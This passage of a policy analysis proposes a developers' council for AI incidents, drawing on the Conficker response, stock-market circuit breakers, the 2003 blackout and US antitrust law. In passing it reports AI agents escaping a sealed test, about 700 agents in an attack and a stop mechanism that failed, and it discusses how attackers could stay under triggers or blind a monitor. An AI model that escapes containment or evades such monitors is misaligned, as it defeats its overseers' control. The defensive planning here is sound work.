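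The group also made mistakes. In March it failed to register two domains (three, according to another passage of the study), and more machines picked up the new version, nearly a million in all. Members blamed human error, and the lack of staff made it worse, because volunteers with full-time jobs had little time to check the lists. Nobody could give orders either. One participant said, "We couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do." No one identified the malware's author, but the group's biggest failure was in cleaning infected computers, at least five million of which remained.

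Several of the design choices for a developers' council would have helped the group responding to the worm. ICANN had to reach the national registries through whatever contacts it could find, and only afterwards began naming a security contact for each. By late March the mailing list had at least 300 members, too many to make major decisions, and some feared that the worm's author was reading it. The group had split into six subgroups in mid-March, about a month after first seriously considering it. A core subgroup of about a dozen people made the main decisions by consensus, and the others handled malware analysis, domain registration, data, clean-up and public relations. Almost everyone praised the split and many wished it had come sooner, though the subgroups did not always keep one another informed.

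Participants also wanted a paid staff of two or three, and none asked for more than five. Five would be enough to run a secretariat during office hours, but barely enough to keep one desk staffed day and night.

None of the 15 participants recommended a permanent organisation for all threats, which counts against a standing council. They reasoned that every threat is different and calls for different people, so they preferred small groups that form for each case and share permanent tools and contacts. This is good advice for the internet as a whole, where the next worm might involve entirely different companies. It applies less to frontier AI, where incidents would need the same few developers nearly every time and those developers might not have 68 days to find each other. A council could still follow part of the advice by keeping its contact list, channel and secretariat permanent and forming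 a new task group for each incident.

It is also uncertain how much harm the group prevented. The Rendon Group says publicity may have scared the author off, or the author may never have intended a major attack. The case shows that competitors will share data and act together for a long time. ICANN's own review (2010) describes a containment period of nearly a year. Many participants said they had not prepared for such a long effort, and several complained of burnout. A council therefore needs a rule for ending or handing over a response as well as for starting one.

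### Exercises

Drills would show whether a design works before a real incident happens. Mehta proposes staging an insider's attempt to steal from a company's internal agent, an attack on the software and data used in training, and a sudden rise in capabilities at several companies. Observers would measure how long it takes to rank the incident, how many companies adopt the countermeasures, how long the intruder remains inside and how good the disclosure is. He would then compare the results with those of companies working without his system. His paper contains no experiments, so the benefit is still a hypothesis.

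Governments have little experience for a council to draw on. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that only seven had relatively stable arrangements for cross-border warnings, shared case studies and joint exercises. The Conference points to multinational public health exercises as a model.

Developers could start with something simpler, an unannounced call to every duty officer once a month. With six members, this would give 72 results a year. If the true answer rate were 0.9, the measured rate would usually fall within about 0.07 of it, which is precise enough to tell a company with a working rota from one without. The calls should come at night and at weekends, and some should end with an engineer revoking a test key or stopping a test run. OpenAI didn't discover that its automatic stop didn't work until it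 needed it on 20 September.

Routine calls are much worse at revealing failures with a shared cause. If such a failure occurs in 5% of emergencies, a year of monthly drills has a 54% chance of missing it. The organisers would have to simulate one, for example by forbidding everyone to use the main channel, or any Google, Microsoft or Amazon service, during the exercise.

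## Joint measures and who may order them before the council meets

If the council takes an hour to assemble, someone else may have to act before it meets. How much the members should let that person do depends mainly on how much harm a measure would do if the alarm proved false, and on whether anyone could undo it.

### What developers could do together

The table lists seven measures, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

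| Measure | Purpose | Cost if the alarm is false | Can developers undo it? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share indicators of attack, such as web addresses and patterns of queries | Lets other members look for the same intruder | Staff time; a leak could alert the attacker | No, but the harm is usually small | A secure channel and a common format |
| Block accounts and credentials | Cuts off the person or agent behind the incident | A legitimate customer loses service | Yes, within minutes | A way to match accounts across companies |
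| Warn cloud providers and victims | Lets them close a security hole or look for a stolen model | Needless alarm and perhaps publicity | No | A contact list that works at night |
| Restrict a capability, such as writing attack code | Removes the dangerous use and keeps the rest of the service | Legitimate users lose the capability, including defenders | Yes | Filters that staff can tighten worldwide |
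| Suspend a model's tool use | Stops it from acting on other systems while it still answers questions | Customers' automated work stops halfway | Mostly; some interrupted tasks need repair | A central switch for every tool |
| Withdraw a model | Ends all use of it on the developer's servers | Every customer loses it or gets an older version | Yes | A list of every running copy and a version to fall back on |
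| Halt training runs | Stops agents that misbehave in training | Idle computers and lost time | Yes, from the last saved copy | A stop that the agents cannot reach, and recent saved copies |

Some measures cost almost nothing but cannot be undone. After sharing an indicator, for example, the sender cannot make the recipients forget it. A halted training run is easy to restart, but the halt is expensive. If a run uses 100,000 chips that each rent for $2 an hour, a false alarm that stops it for three hours wastes $600,000, plus any unsaved work. A company that spends billions on computing could afford that mistake several times a year.

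Developers have published little about how fast they can carry out the larger measures. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has escalation thresholds, response leads and engineers on call, but it did not say how long a rollback takes. The Chinese developer Z.ai said that it can return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. It also said that it had tested a full rollback in the past year, including on models it uses internally, and that it has a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. The Institute's entries on incident reporting for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI contain no comparable statement.

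These are the companies' own answers to a survey, and even Z.ai's figure is slow for a fast-moving incident. The flood of calls made with the stolen access key lasted 30 hours, so a measure that took 12 hours to carry out would have missed two fifths of it. A developer can also roll back only the copies it runs itself. Z.ai could not have withdrawn the copy of its GLM-5.2 model that Hugging Face ran for Hugging Face's own investigation in July. Even on its own systems, OpenAI needed six days in July to find and shut down the last version of a model it thought it had stopped.

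When a developer cannot switch off its AI system, others have to act. In early 2026 many Chinese companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an AI agent whose code anyone can download. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that regulators responded by restricting its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The paper also suggests having cloud providers cut off computing power to a model that is copying itself from machine to machine.

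### Three ways to act without a new vote

**Delegated authority** is power that the council gives in advance to an officer or committee to act without a new vote. It suits measures that need judgement but affect few people, such as blocking an account that two members have traced to the same attacker, or warning a likely victim. For example, an officer can phone the customer to ask about a strange log entry before blocking the account. But officers can hesitate, so their mandate should specify when they must act as well as when they may.

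A **trigger** is a condition, fixed in advance, that starts a set measure or a consultation when it is met. It eliminates the time spent deciding whether to respond. It works only if a machine can measure the condition and a mistaken start does little damage. Stopping a single test run when its agent reaches the internet meets both requirements, as does freezing an access key when its use suddenly multiplies, but withdrawing a model with millions of users meets neither.

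An officer can also start a temporary measure that lapses at a fixed hour unless enough council members vote to keep it, which is the reverse of the silence procedure. This power suits costly but reversible steps such as restricting a capability, suspending tool use, withdrawing a hosted model or halting training. At the answer rate assumed earlier, a six-member council would nearly always reach its quorum within an hour, so a limit of a few hours would rarely end a measure just because members were asleep. The officer should not be able to renew a measure alone, because one meant to last six hours could then run for a week.

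Publishing the details of a flaw is both dangerous and irreversible, so it should wait for the council.

A simple calculation shows when acting early makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that the incident is real, *h* the harm per hour that the measure would prevent, *c* its cost per hour, *F* the one-off cost of starting and ending it, and *w* the hours until the council can decide. Acting now is worthwhile if

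*p* × *h* × *w* > *c* × *w* + *F*

which means that

*p* > *c*/*h* + *F*/(*h* × *w*)

Suppose that suspending tool use would prevent $20 million of harm an hour if the incident is real, but would cost customers $1 million an hour and ruin $10 million of work in progress either way. If the council is four hours away, the officer should suspend tool use once the incident is at least 17.5% likely to be real. If the council can meet in one hour, the officer should wait until the probability reaches 55%, because acting early would prevent less harm for the same one-off loss of $10 million. For a measure with the same hourly figures but no one-off loss, a 5% chance is enough however soon the council meets.

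Harm rarely grows at a steady rate, and nobody will know *h* when the officer has to decide. The formula is therefore more useful to the people who write the officer's mandate than to the officer.

### How stock exchanges halt trading

American stock exchanges compete with one another, yet since 1988 they have had an automatic joint measure. After share prices fell by more than a fifth on 19 October 1987, they agreed on circuit breakers, which stop trading everywhere when the market falls too far in one day. The current levels, set out in the SEC's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, use the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. If the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. (The SEC is the American market regulator. From 3:25 p.m. only the 20% level applies.)

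A central system reads the index once a second and sends a message when it crosses a level, and the exchanges then stop trading in every share without a vote. The market fell to the 7% level on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On 16 March it did so one second after opening. The exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities each time, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from trading and investment firms.

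On each of the four days, the New York Stock Exchange expected a halt and opened a conference call with other exchanges, regulators and clearing houses, which it kept open until all trading had resumed. The futures exchange CME does not receive the automatic signal, so its staff heard the announcement on the call and stopped trading manually about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. A developers' council could copy this by setting a lower warning level that triggers only a call. The duty officers would then already be on the line when a measure started, and a company without the automatic equipment could apply it manually.

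The exchanges took more than two decades to choose the levels. In 1988 they set the triggers at falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, then equal to 12% and 19%. Share prices rose so much that by early 1997 a fall of 250 points was less than 4%. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points, but these still stopped trading twice on 27 October 1997, first at a fall of 4.5% and then, for the rest of the day, at about 7%. The SEC's staff found that the index had fallen as far as the first trigger on 11 earlier days since 1945, and saw little evidence that the market had needed a halt.

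In 1998 the exchanges set their circuit breakers to halt trading after falls of 10, 20 and 30%, which turned out to be too high. On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes. Some shares traded at one cent, but no circuit breaker was triggered. The present thresholds date from 2012.

An AI trigger could go out of date in the same way. A limit on the number of calls to a model, or on the computing power behind it, would mean something different after a year of growth. The council would do better to define such triggers relative to recent normal use and to review them regularly.

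Critics of circuit breakers worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt locks them in. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices in March 2020 seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found in detailed trading data that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group also rejected the magnet effect at the lower levels, because on all four days when trading halted, the index kept falling past 7% after trading resumed but never reached 13%. The Federation and the Working Group were both judging the exchanges' own system. Four halts within ten days of one crisis are also too few to settle the question.

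Developers face a worse version of the problem than exchanges do, because an intruder who knows the trigger can deliberately stay just below it. Mistakes and delays are also harder for developers to repair. In March 2020 the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had gone through after the halts, but developers cannot reverse the theft of a model's weights.

### Grid coordinators and the 2003 blackout

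The North American power grid relies on delegated authority. Each area has a reliability coordinator, an organisation that monitors the area and can give orders to the companies running its power lines and generators. *Reliability Coordination* (2017), a standard from NERC, which writes the grid's reliability rules, requires the coordinator to act when reliability is at risk, either directly or by giving instructions. A company must obey unless it physically cannot or obeying would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. If it cannot obey, it must tell the coordinator.

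Two features of these rules would be useful to developers. The coordinator's power does not depend on anyone declaring an emergency, so a company cannot delay by arguing about whether there is one. When neighbouring coordinators disagree about whether there is an emergency, NERC's *Coordination Among Reliability Coordinators* requires the others to carry out the plan of the one that identified it, again with exceptions for safety and law. Among developers, the same rule would let one worried company commit the rest to a measure. There would be false alarms, so the rule should cover only short measures that are easy to reverse.

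The blackout of 14 August 2003 showed what can happen when an operator does not act. Computers at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, began to fail at 14:14. Between 15:05 and 15:57 the company lost three major transmission lines. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) titles this hour "Three FE 345-kV Transmission Line Failures and Many Phone Calls". Another line went out at 16:05:57. Within seven minutes the blackout had spread from the Akron area across much of the northeastern United States and Canada, and 263 power plants had shut down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The affected area had about 50 million people, and estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

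The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that Allison Silverstein, an adviser to the chairman of the federal energy regulator, told reporters FirstEnergy could have stopped the blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand in northern Ohio. That is about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts that the blackout eventually affected. An operator who makes such a cut is certain to leave some customers without power, but the larger blackout it is meant to prevent might not have happened anyway. If the cut works, nobody sees the blackout it prevented. A developer's duty officer would face the same choice before suspending a large customer.

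In Ohio, however, lack of awareness was a bigger problem than lack of nerve. The task force concluded that FirstEnergy did not understand how far its system had deteriorated, and an operator who thinks the grid is fine will not use its authority to cut demand. The task force's first recommendation was to replace the voluntary reliability rules with compulsory ones backed by penalties. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Interconnection Reliability Operating Limits* (2011) also addressed the lack of information, approving standards that aim to ensure that coordinators have the data they need and then act promptly.

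An officer in the secretariat of a developers' council would know much less than a grid coordinator, because developers are unlikely to let rivals' staff watch their training runs and customer traffic live. The officer should therefore have authority to order measures that rely on reports from members and victims, such as blocking a known attacker's accounts and sending warnings. Each company's own duty officer, who can see its systems, is better placed to suspend tool use or stop a training run.

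### Plans made in advance and the difficulty of defining triggers

Zhang and colleagues propose deciding how to respond to dangerous models long before an incident. Their paper, which first appeared in November 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, recommends that Chinese regulators require a "frontier safety policy" from each leading developer. The developer would name the dangerous abilities it tests for, such as helping to build biological weapons, and the level at which each ability calls for more protection. It would also commit to specific safeguards at each level.

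The paper fits its measures into the four phases of China's emergency law. To prepare, companies share threat information and set up channels to the authorities. To get early warning, they test models regularly and monitor users' queries, while cloud providers look for models that are copying themselves. Once an emergency begins, a developer repairs the flaw, suspends or restricts public and staff access to the model, and reports to regulators or the public. Afterwards, the developer investigates without assigning blame and rehearses the incident and any near misses.

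Zhang and colleagues write that thresholds set off planned measures automatically and so spare developers the chaos of improvising. This is plausible for safeguards that a company adds before releasing a model. But a duty officer cannot learn from a test of a model's abilities that an agent escaped ten minutes ago. In July OpenAI already suspected that its agents might be good at breaking into computers, since it was testing them for that ability. Zhang and colleagues concede that safety policies mainly serve the first two phases and that the response itself needs further measures.

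Companies may also abandon such promises. Eight of the 20 companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks had not done so, according to the paper. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, citing collective action problems. A trigger that stopped several rivals at once would weaken that reason for dropping a commitment.

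An incident trigger has to refer to an event that somebody can observe. Legal definitions often don't. The EU AI Act refers to "serious harm to a person's health", but Gomez and colleagues point out that developers have no measurable threshold for it. California's SB 53 sets clear but very high thresholds, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach of the EU's rules for banks' computer systems, whose criteria include whether a failure affects more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, or lasts over 24 hours. A duty officer could check the number of users within minutes, but the 24-hour criterion would be met too late to help in a fast-moving incident.

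Another difficulty is that a trigger may apply only to individual events. At the peak of an incident involving xAI's chatbot Grok, users were generating about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might score two or three on a five-point severity scale, while all the images together would score four or five. A useful trigger would count related events together. For harm that never stops entirely, the researchers suggest reacting to an abnormal change in its rate, as banks do with fraud losses.

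They list three kinds of event that should be escalated before anyone has confirmed harm: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. When they tried out their criteria, a case about an autonomous agent, which they classify under loss of control, was graded only an "alert", one grade below escalation. The grades measure the need for international coordination, so the result may be correct, but it shows that a duty officer couldn't rely on the phrase "loss of control" alone to decide whether to escalate.

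A trigger for developers could be narrower, applying, for example, whenever an agent in a sealed test receives a reply from an outside address. Software can check this condition, which would have covered both the escape on 8 July and the questions to a public chatbot on 20 September. Monitoring would still have had to detect the reply, and the stop would have had to work, which it did not in September. Narrow triggers cover only the incidents that somebody has anticipated, so officers need discretion for other incidents.

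### When automatic measures do harm

The main objection to acting without a vote is that automatic measures misfire. The 2003 blackout is an example of this as well as of inaction. The line that went out at 16:05:57 had no fault. A protective relay disconnected it because the heavy load on it registered as a short circuit. Other relays, each also protecting its own equipment, then helped to spread the blackout.

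Real incidents are rare compared with normal activity, so even an accurate trigger produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agent tests a day and one of them is a real escape. A trigger that catches 99% of escapes and is set off by only 0.1% of normal tests would produce about ten false alarms for every real one. The developer could tolerate ending ten tests a day by mistake, but not withdrawing a model worldwide that often.

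Requiring two independent signs would cut false alarms to about one every hundred days while still catching 98% of escapes. In practice, two monitors often make the same mistake, so the gain would be smaller. The requirement also helps an attacker, who would have to blind only one monitor to prevent the measure.

Attackers might also set off a measure on purpose. A criminal who had stolen a hospital's access key could use it to imitate a known attack until every developer blocked the hospital. A more ambitious attacker could provoke all the leading developers into restricting their models' security skills, then strike while defenders couldn't use them. Hugging Face had a similar problem in July, when the ordinary safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests for help analysing the attack.

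Keeping measures narrow is the best protection. Stock exchanges can halt the whole market, but they also pause trading in a single share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a set band for 15 seconds. Developers could similarly stop one test, key or tool before they restrict a whole model. But narrow measures are weak against an attacker active in many places at once. About 700 agents took part in the July attack, and stopping any one of them would have made little difference.

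Developers could exempt known defenders, such as hospitals' security teams, from a joint restriction, but they would have to approve these defenders in advance, and the next victim may not be on the list. The exempt accounts would also become valuable to thieves, because they would keep working when all others had stopped.

An expiry time limits the damage from a false alarm, but a patient attacker can wait for the measure to expire. An attacker who disrupts the members' communications could even end a measure early by keeping the council from meeting. One option is to extend the measure once, for the same number of hours, if too few members respond to hold a valid vote. The council would have to accept that an unjustified measure might then last twice as long.

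Reviewing each measure afterwards helps only with the next incident, and there may be few incidents to learn from. Market-wide circuit breakers stopped trading on only five days between 1988 and early 2021. Exchanges therefore depend heavily on drills, which they hold four times a year. While preparing one in 2019, they found they had different plans for reopening on the morning after a full-day halt. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, the same month that trading halted four times. Developers would need to rehearse turning their models back on as well as shutting them down.

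## Why rivals may hold back, and what law and governments can change

A company that has rehearsed a joint measure may still refuse to carry it out in a real incident if doing so would lose it customers and money. Its lawyers may also advise against it. Both problems slow the decision to respond, and better phone lines or voting rules do little to solve either.

### Who pays for preparedness

Mengesha argues that developers underinvest in joint response because its benefits are spread widely while its costs fall on the company that prepares. Good preparation by one company helps its customers, its rivals and the public, but only that company has to slow development, narrow a product or keep staff on standby. Each company is therefore tempted to leave the preparation to the others, which economists call free riding.

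Mengesha also explains why a company might avoid writing its plans down. Vague plans leave managers free to bargain with regulators and competitors, while a written trigger limits that freedom. Thresholds also take a lot of work to set and are easy to get wrong. Overly sensitive thresholds are discredited by false alarms, while lax ones let harm build up unnoticed.

Cost is unlikely to be what stops developers from setting up a round-the-clock desk, because the five or six salaries it needs are trivial for a company that spends billions on computing. Cost is a much better explanation for why no developer has promised to suspend a product because of a rival's incident.

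As evidence, Mengesha cites experiments that Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran to study climate agreements. The players could avert a shared catastrophe if together they contributed enough money. When they didn't know how much was enough, contributions fell sharply. According to Mengesha, each player was unsure what the others would do, expected less of them, and so gave less. Developers are in a similar position, because none knows how much danger would prompt the others to act. But developers can sign contracts and let outsiders check that they keep them, so they may do better than the players in the laboratory.

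Mengesha proposes that developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments show one another their "if-then" plans before a crisis. Many developers have already published triggers. He wants them also to disclose what they would do once a trigger is met, who would decide, and how. A public authority would keep the plans in a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write the scenarios, each participant would file a dated plan in a standard format, and the registry's staff would look for gaps and overlaps. Many people could be allowed to read the scenarios, but only the participants and the authority would see the plans.

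Suppose a developer's plan for stolen weights assumes that cloud providers will search for the copy within an hour, but the largest provider's plan requires its lawyers to see a signed request first. Anyone who compares the two plans can spot the problem months before a theft, in time for the companies to agree on the wording of the request.

Exchanging plans helps companies that want to cooperate but don't know what the others will do. It does less to restrain a company that would rather not cooperate, since that company could file an impressive plan and ignore it. Mengesha acknowledges this danger and suggests that companies post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when the triggers in their own plans were met. Governments could also give companies with good plans lighter regulation, access to public computing power or a better chance of winning contracts.

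He thinks a registry could start with a few willing participants, since even partial coordination makes the others' behaviour more predictable. This argument holds for warnings, which help whoever receives them, but less so for suspensions, because an attacker who loses access to the participants' models can often switch to another company's.

### Fear of abandonment and fear of entrapment

In 1984, the political scientist Glenn Snyder described two fears that members of alliances have. One is **abandonment**, in which an ally fails to help when it matters. The other is **entrapment**, in which an ally drags them into a conflict they have no interest in fighting. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other. A country that firmly promises support reassures its ally, but also makes it easier for that ally to drag it into a war.

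Developers have reason to fear both abandonment and entrapment. If a company suspends its coding tool to stop an attacker, its rivals may keep theirs running and sign up its customers. A company whose own systems are sound may lose a day's revenue because a competitor tested its agents carelessly, then lose another day's revenue a month later. Article 5 of the NATO treaty lets each ally choose how to help, which limits entrapment but leaves more room for abandonment.

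Snyder wrote about states that shared a military adversary. Developers are more tempted to abandon each other, because a company can profit directly from its rival's trouble.

### When a company would comply

Suppose that the council asks a member to suspend a service. A member that considers only its own losses will comply if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, *L* is the harm this member would suffer if nobody acted, *r* is the share of that harm its compliance would avert, and *c* is what it would lose by complying.

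Suppose compliance costs $100 million and averts a tenth of the harm. A member with $10 billion at stake would save $1 billion if the alarm were real, so it should comply if the alarm is more than 10% likely to be real. A member with only $2 billion at stake would save $200 million, so it should comply only if the probability exceeds 50%. The figures are illustrative, but they show how two companies that receive the same warning and believe it equally can reach opposite decisions.

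The condition also quantifies Mengesha's argument about diffuse benefits. If the incident would cost society $50 billion, compliance would save society $5 billion, and suspending the service would be worthwhile at any probability above 2%. Between 2% and 50%, the member with $2 billion at stake would refuse to suspend it, even though doing so would do more good than harm. Making developers liable for more of the damage would narrow this range.

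Abandonment affects *r*. If an attacker can move to any model that is still running, one member's suspension achieves little unless the other five also act. If each of the five complies with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all five comply only 59% of the time. If the suspension is useless unless all five comply, the required probability rises from 10% to 17% for the member with $10 billion at stake, and from 50% to 85% for the one with $2 billion. A binding agreement would bring the required probabilities back down by making the others more likely to comply.

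The cost *c* also depends on what the others do. Suppose $60 million of the $100 million is business the company would lose to rivals that stay open. If all six suspend the same service at once, those customers have nowhere else to go, so the cost falls to $40 million. The member with $2 billion at stake should then comply once the alarm is more than 20% likely to be real. A fund that compensated members for false alarms would have a similar effect and reduce the fear of entrapment, particularly if the company that caused the incident paid into it.

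Managers also act for reasons the formula leaves out, such as conscience, reputation and pressure from their own staff. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 without a request from a council. The formula better predicts how companies will treat requests that arise from someone else's incident.

A joint suspension saves each developer the business it would lose to rivals by suspending alone. This is a strong commercial argument for acting together, but it would also make competition lawyers wary, because competition law exists to protect customers' freedom to switch suppliers.

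### Why a joint suspension may break competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it in two ways (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). They treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, without examining their actual effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits.

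If six developers agree to withdraw their models for a day, customers get less of a product than if each company had decided alone. That looks like an agreement to restrict output, which courts treat as illegal per se when its only purpose is to stifle competition. Felstead discusses a related case where developers agree to pause work on a type of model once tests reveal a dangerous ability. He thinks such a pause could be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could easily regard it as an output restriction.

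A good motive offers rivals limited protection under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that public safety justifications do badly in court even under the rule of reason.

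An emergency suspension would probably fare better under antitrust law than an agreement to slow development. It would last hours, respond to a particular event and end automatically, so it would be hard to portray as a scheme to keep prices up. The wording would matter too. In its guide *AI Pacing Agreements*, the American law firm Holland & Knight expects courts to view an agreement to slow development collectively very differently from one to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable.

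Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* likewise advises companies to keep making their own decisions and to limit the commercially sensitive information they exchange. A council that followed this advice would issue recommendations that each company could accept or refuse. But a company that fears its rivals will stay open would get little reassurance from a recommendation they can refuse. Lawyers may therefore prefer a weaker council than the one most likely to make members comply.

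Some measures carry much less legal risk. Sending rivals an intruder's web address, for example, reveals nothing about prices or product plans. Blocking the same customer at every company is riskier because it can resemble a boycott. The security committee could reduce that risk by sending members its evidence and letting each decide whether to block the account.

Passing information through a neutral secretariat would not remove the antitrust risk either. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit alleging that Atlantic City casino hotels had fixed room rates through shared software, even though their data went through the software's supplier. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the court stressed that the hotels allegedly knew their competitors also supplied private data and largely followed the software's recommendations. Another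 appeals court had dismissed a similar case about Las Vegas in 2025. Both cases concerned prices, which a safety council has no reason to discuss, but they give it good reason to keep prices, customer numbers and release dates out of its messages.

### What protection the law offers

Developers could make a joint response legally safer in several ways. These differ mainly in whether they cover only sharing information or also suspending a service.

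| Route | What it offers | Would it cover a joint suspension? | Timing or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Assurance that competition law is no obstacle to legitimate sharing of cyber threat information | No | Already published |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | An antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat information and giving related help | Probably not | Needs no approval for each exchange |
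| Justice Department business review or FTC advisory opinion | The agency's view of a particular plan | It could, but would not stop private lawsuits | Often takes months |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule-of-reason treatment and lower damages for joint research | No, it excludes limits on output | Companies must notify the government of a formal venture |
| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | A defence in court for companies that follow an agreement the government has approved | Yes, if the agreement provides for it | The government must approve it beforehand |
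| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | A defence for sharing, mutual help and coordinated delays | Yes for halting development; less clear for a product already in use | A bill introduced in July 2026 |

An advisory opinion takes months, which is too long for a duty officer who needs one during an incident. The delay matters less for a standing council, which could submit its whole list of measures for review beforehand. Just Security's criticism of the procedure applies mainly to researchers who discover a flaw and want to call a colleague at another company that day. Even an approved list would go out of date as models changed, and the agencies would have to review it again.

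The National Cooperative Research and Production Act could help with shared exercises, joint testing and research into faster shutdowns. If a project qualifies, a court applies the rule of reason, and a company that loses pays actual damages rather than triple damages. According to Just Security, informal safety work seldom involves the kind of contract for which a company can file a notification under this law. A council with a written agreement would have one. But the law doesn't cover limits on output, so suspensions would still be unprotected. Felstead proposes amending it to allow short, reviewable restrictions tied to a specific danger.

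Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, comes closest to fitting a joint suspension. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, once the attorney general finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims. In an emergency, they also have a defence against breach-of-contract claims, which would matter to a developer that suddenly cut off paying customers.

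However, the government has to take the initiative and then monitor what the companies do. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic, but the agreement took effect on 17 August, five months after the president declared a national emergency. A developers' council would need its agreement in place before the incident, as well as officials willing to treat an AI accident as a matter of national defence.

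The bill in the table's last row comes from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, with two members of the House. It lists six kinds of risk, including help with weapons of mass destruction, a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI, and theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that significantly threatens national security. Companies would have to prove they acted in good faith and solely to address a listed risk. They would also have to notify the Justice Department before any coordinated delay. If a short message counts as notice, a duty lawyer could send it within minutes, but a waiting period would make the protection useless in a fast-moving incident.

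Just Security's description of the bill mentions delays in developing or releasing AI. Stopping a training run easily fits that description, but withdrawing a model customers already use, or suspending its tools, fits less well, so Congress should mention suspensions explicitly. On 15 September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) cited an unnamed source as saying that sponsors had folded the bill into the annual defence bill. It also reported that the odds of any AI proposal passing before the end of the year were slim.

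An American exemption would also not change foreign law. The European Union enforces its own competition rules, and Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that the EU's chief enforcer sees competition among AI companies as a way to reduce risk.

### The dispute over a waiver in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to slow down together. He acknowledged that some of the coordination would be legally difficult. He wrote that the government would not have to join the companies' safety talks, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver" for some of those talks.

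Three days later, however, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. He compared the talks to cooperation on safety among airlines. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

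FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that regulation would keep new competitors out and that an exemption would then protect established companies even more. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

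Smaller companies share the fear of exclusion. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that a few commercially aligned companies should not set the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Cohere has an interest in saying this because it competes with those companies, but the concern is reasonable. Members of a council of six could share warnings that outsiders never receive, then cite their better security when selling to the same customers. Giving smaller developers the alerts, but no vote on the council, would remove much of that advantage.

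Other officials thought existing law allowed enough cooperation. Mondaq reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under the previous administration, said that legitimate cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

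The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked unnamed antitrust experts a similar question in November. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. The question was about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, so the answers don't show what the experts think of a suspension lasting a few hours.

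Much of the disagreement comes from treating different activities as the same thing. Amodei wanted permission for a slowdown that could last months, while Lehane and Kanter were defending safety cooperation in general. Almost no one in the dispute claimed that the law bars one company from warning another about an intruder. A short joint suspension falls between a warning and a slowdown, and the public statements don't make clear whether it would be legal.

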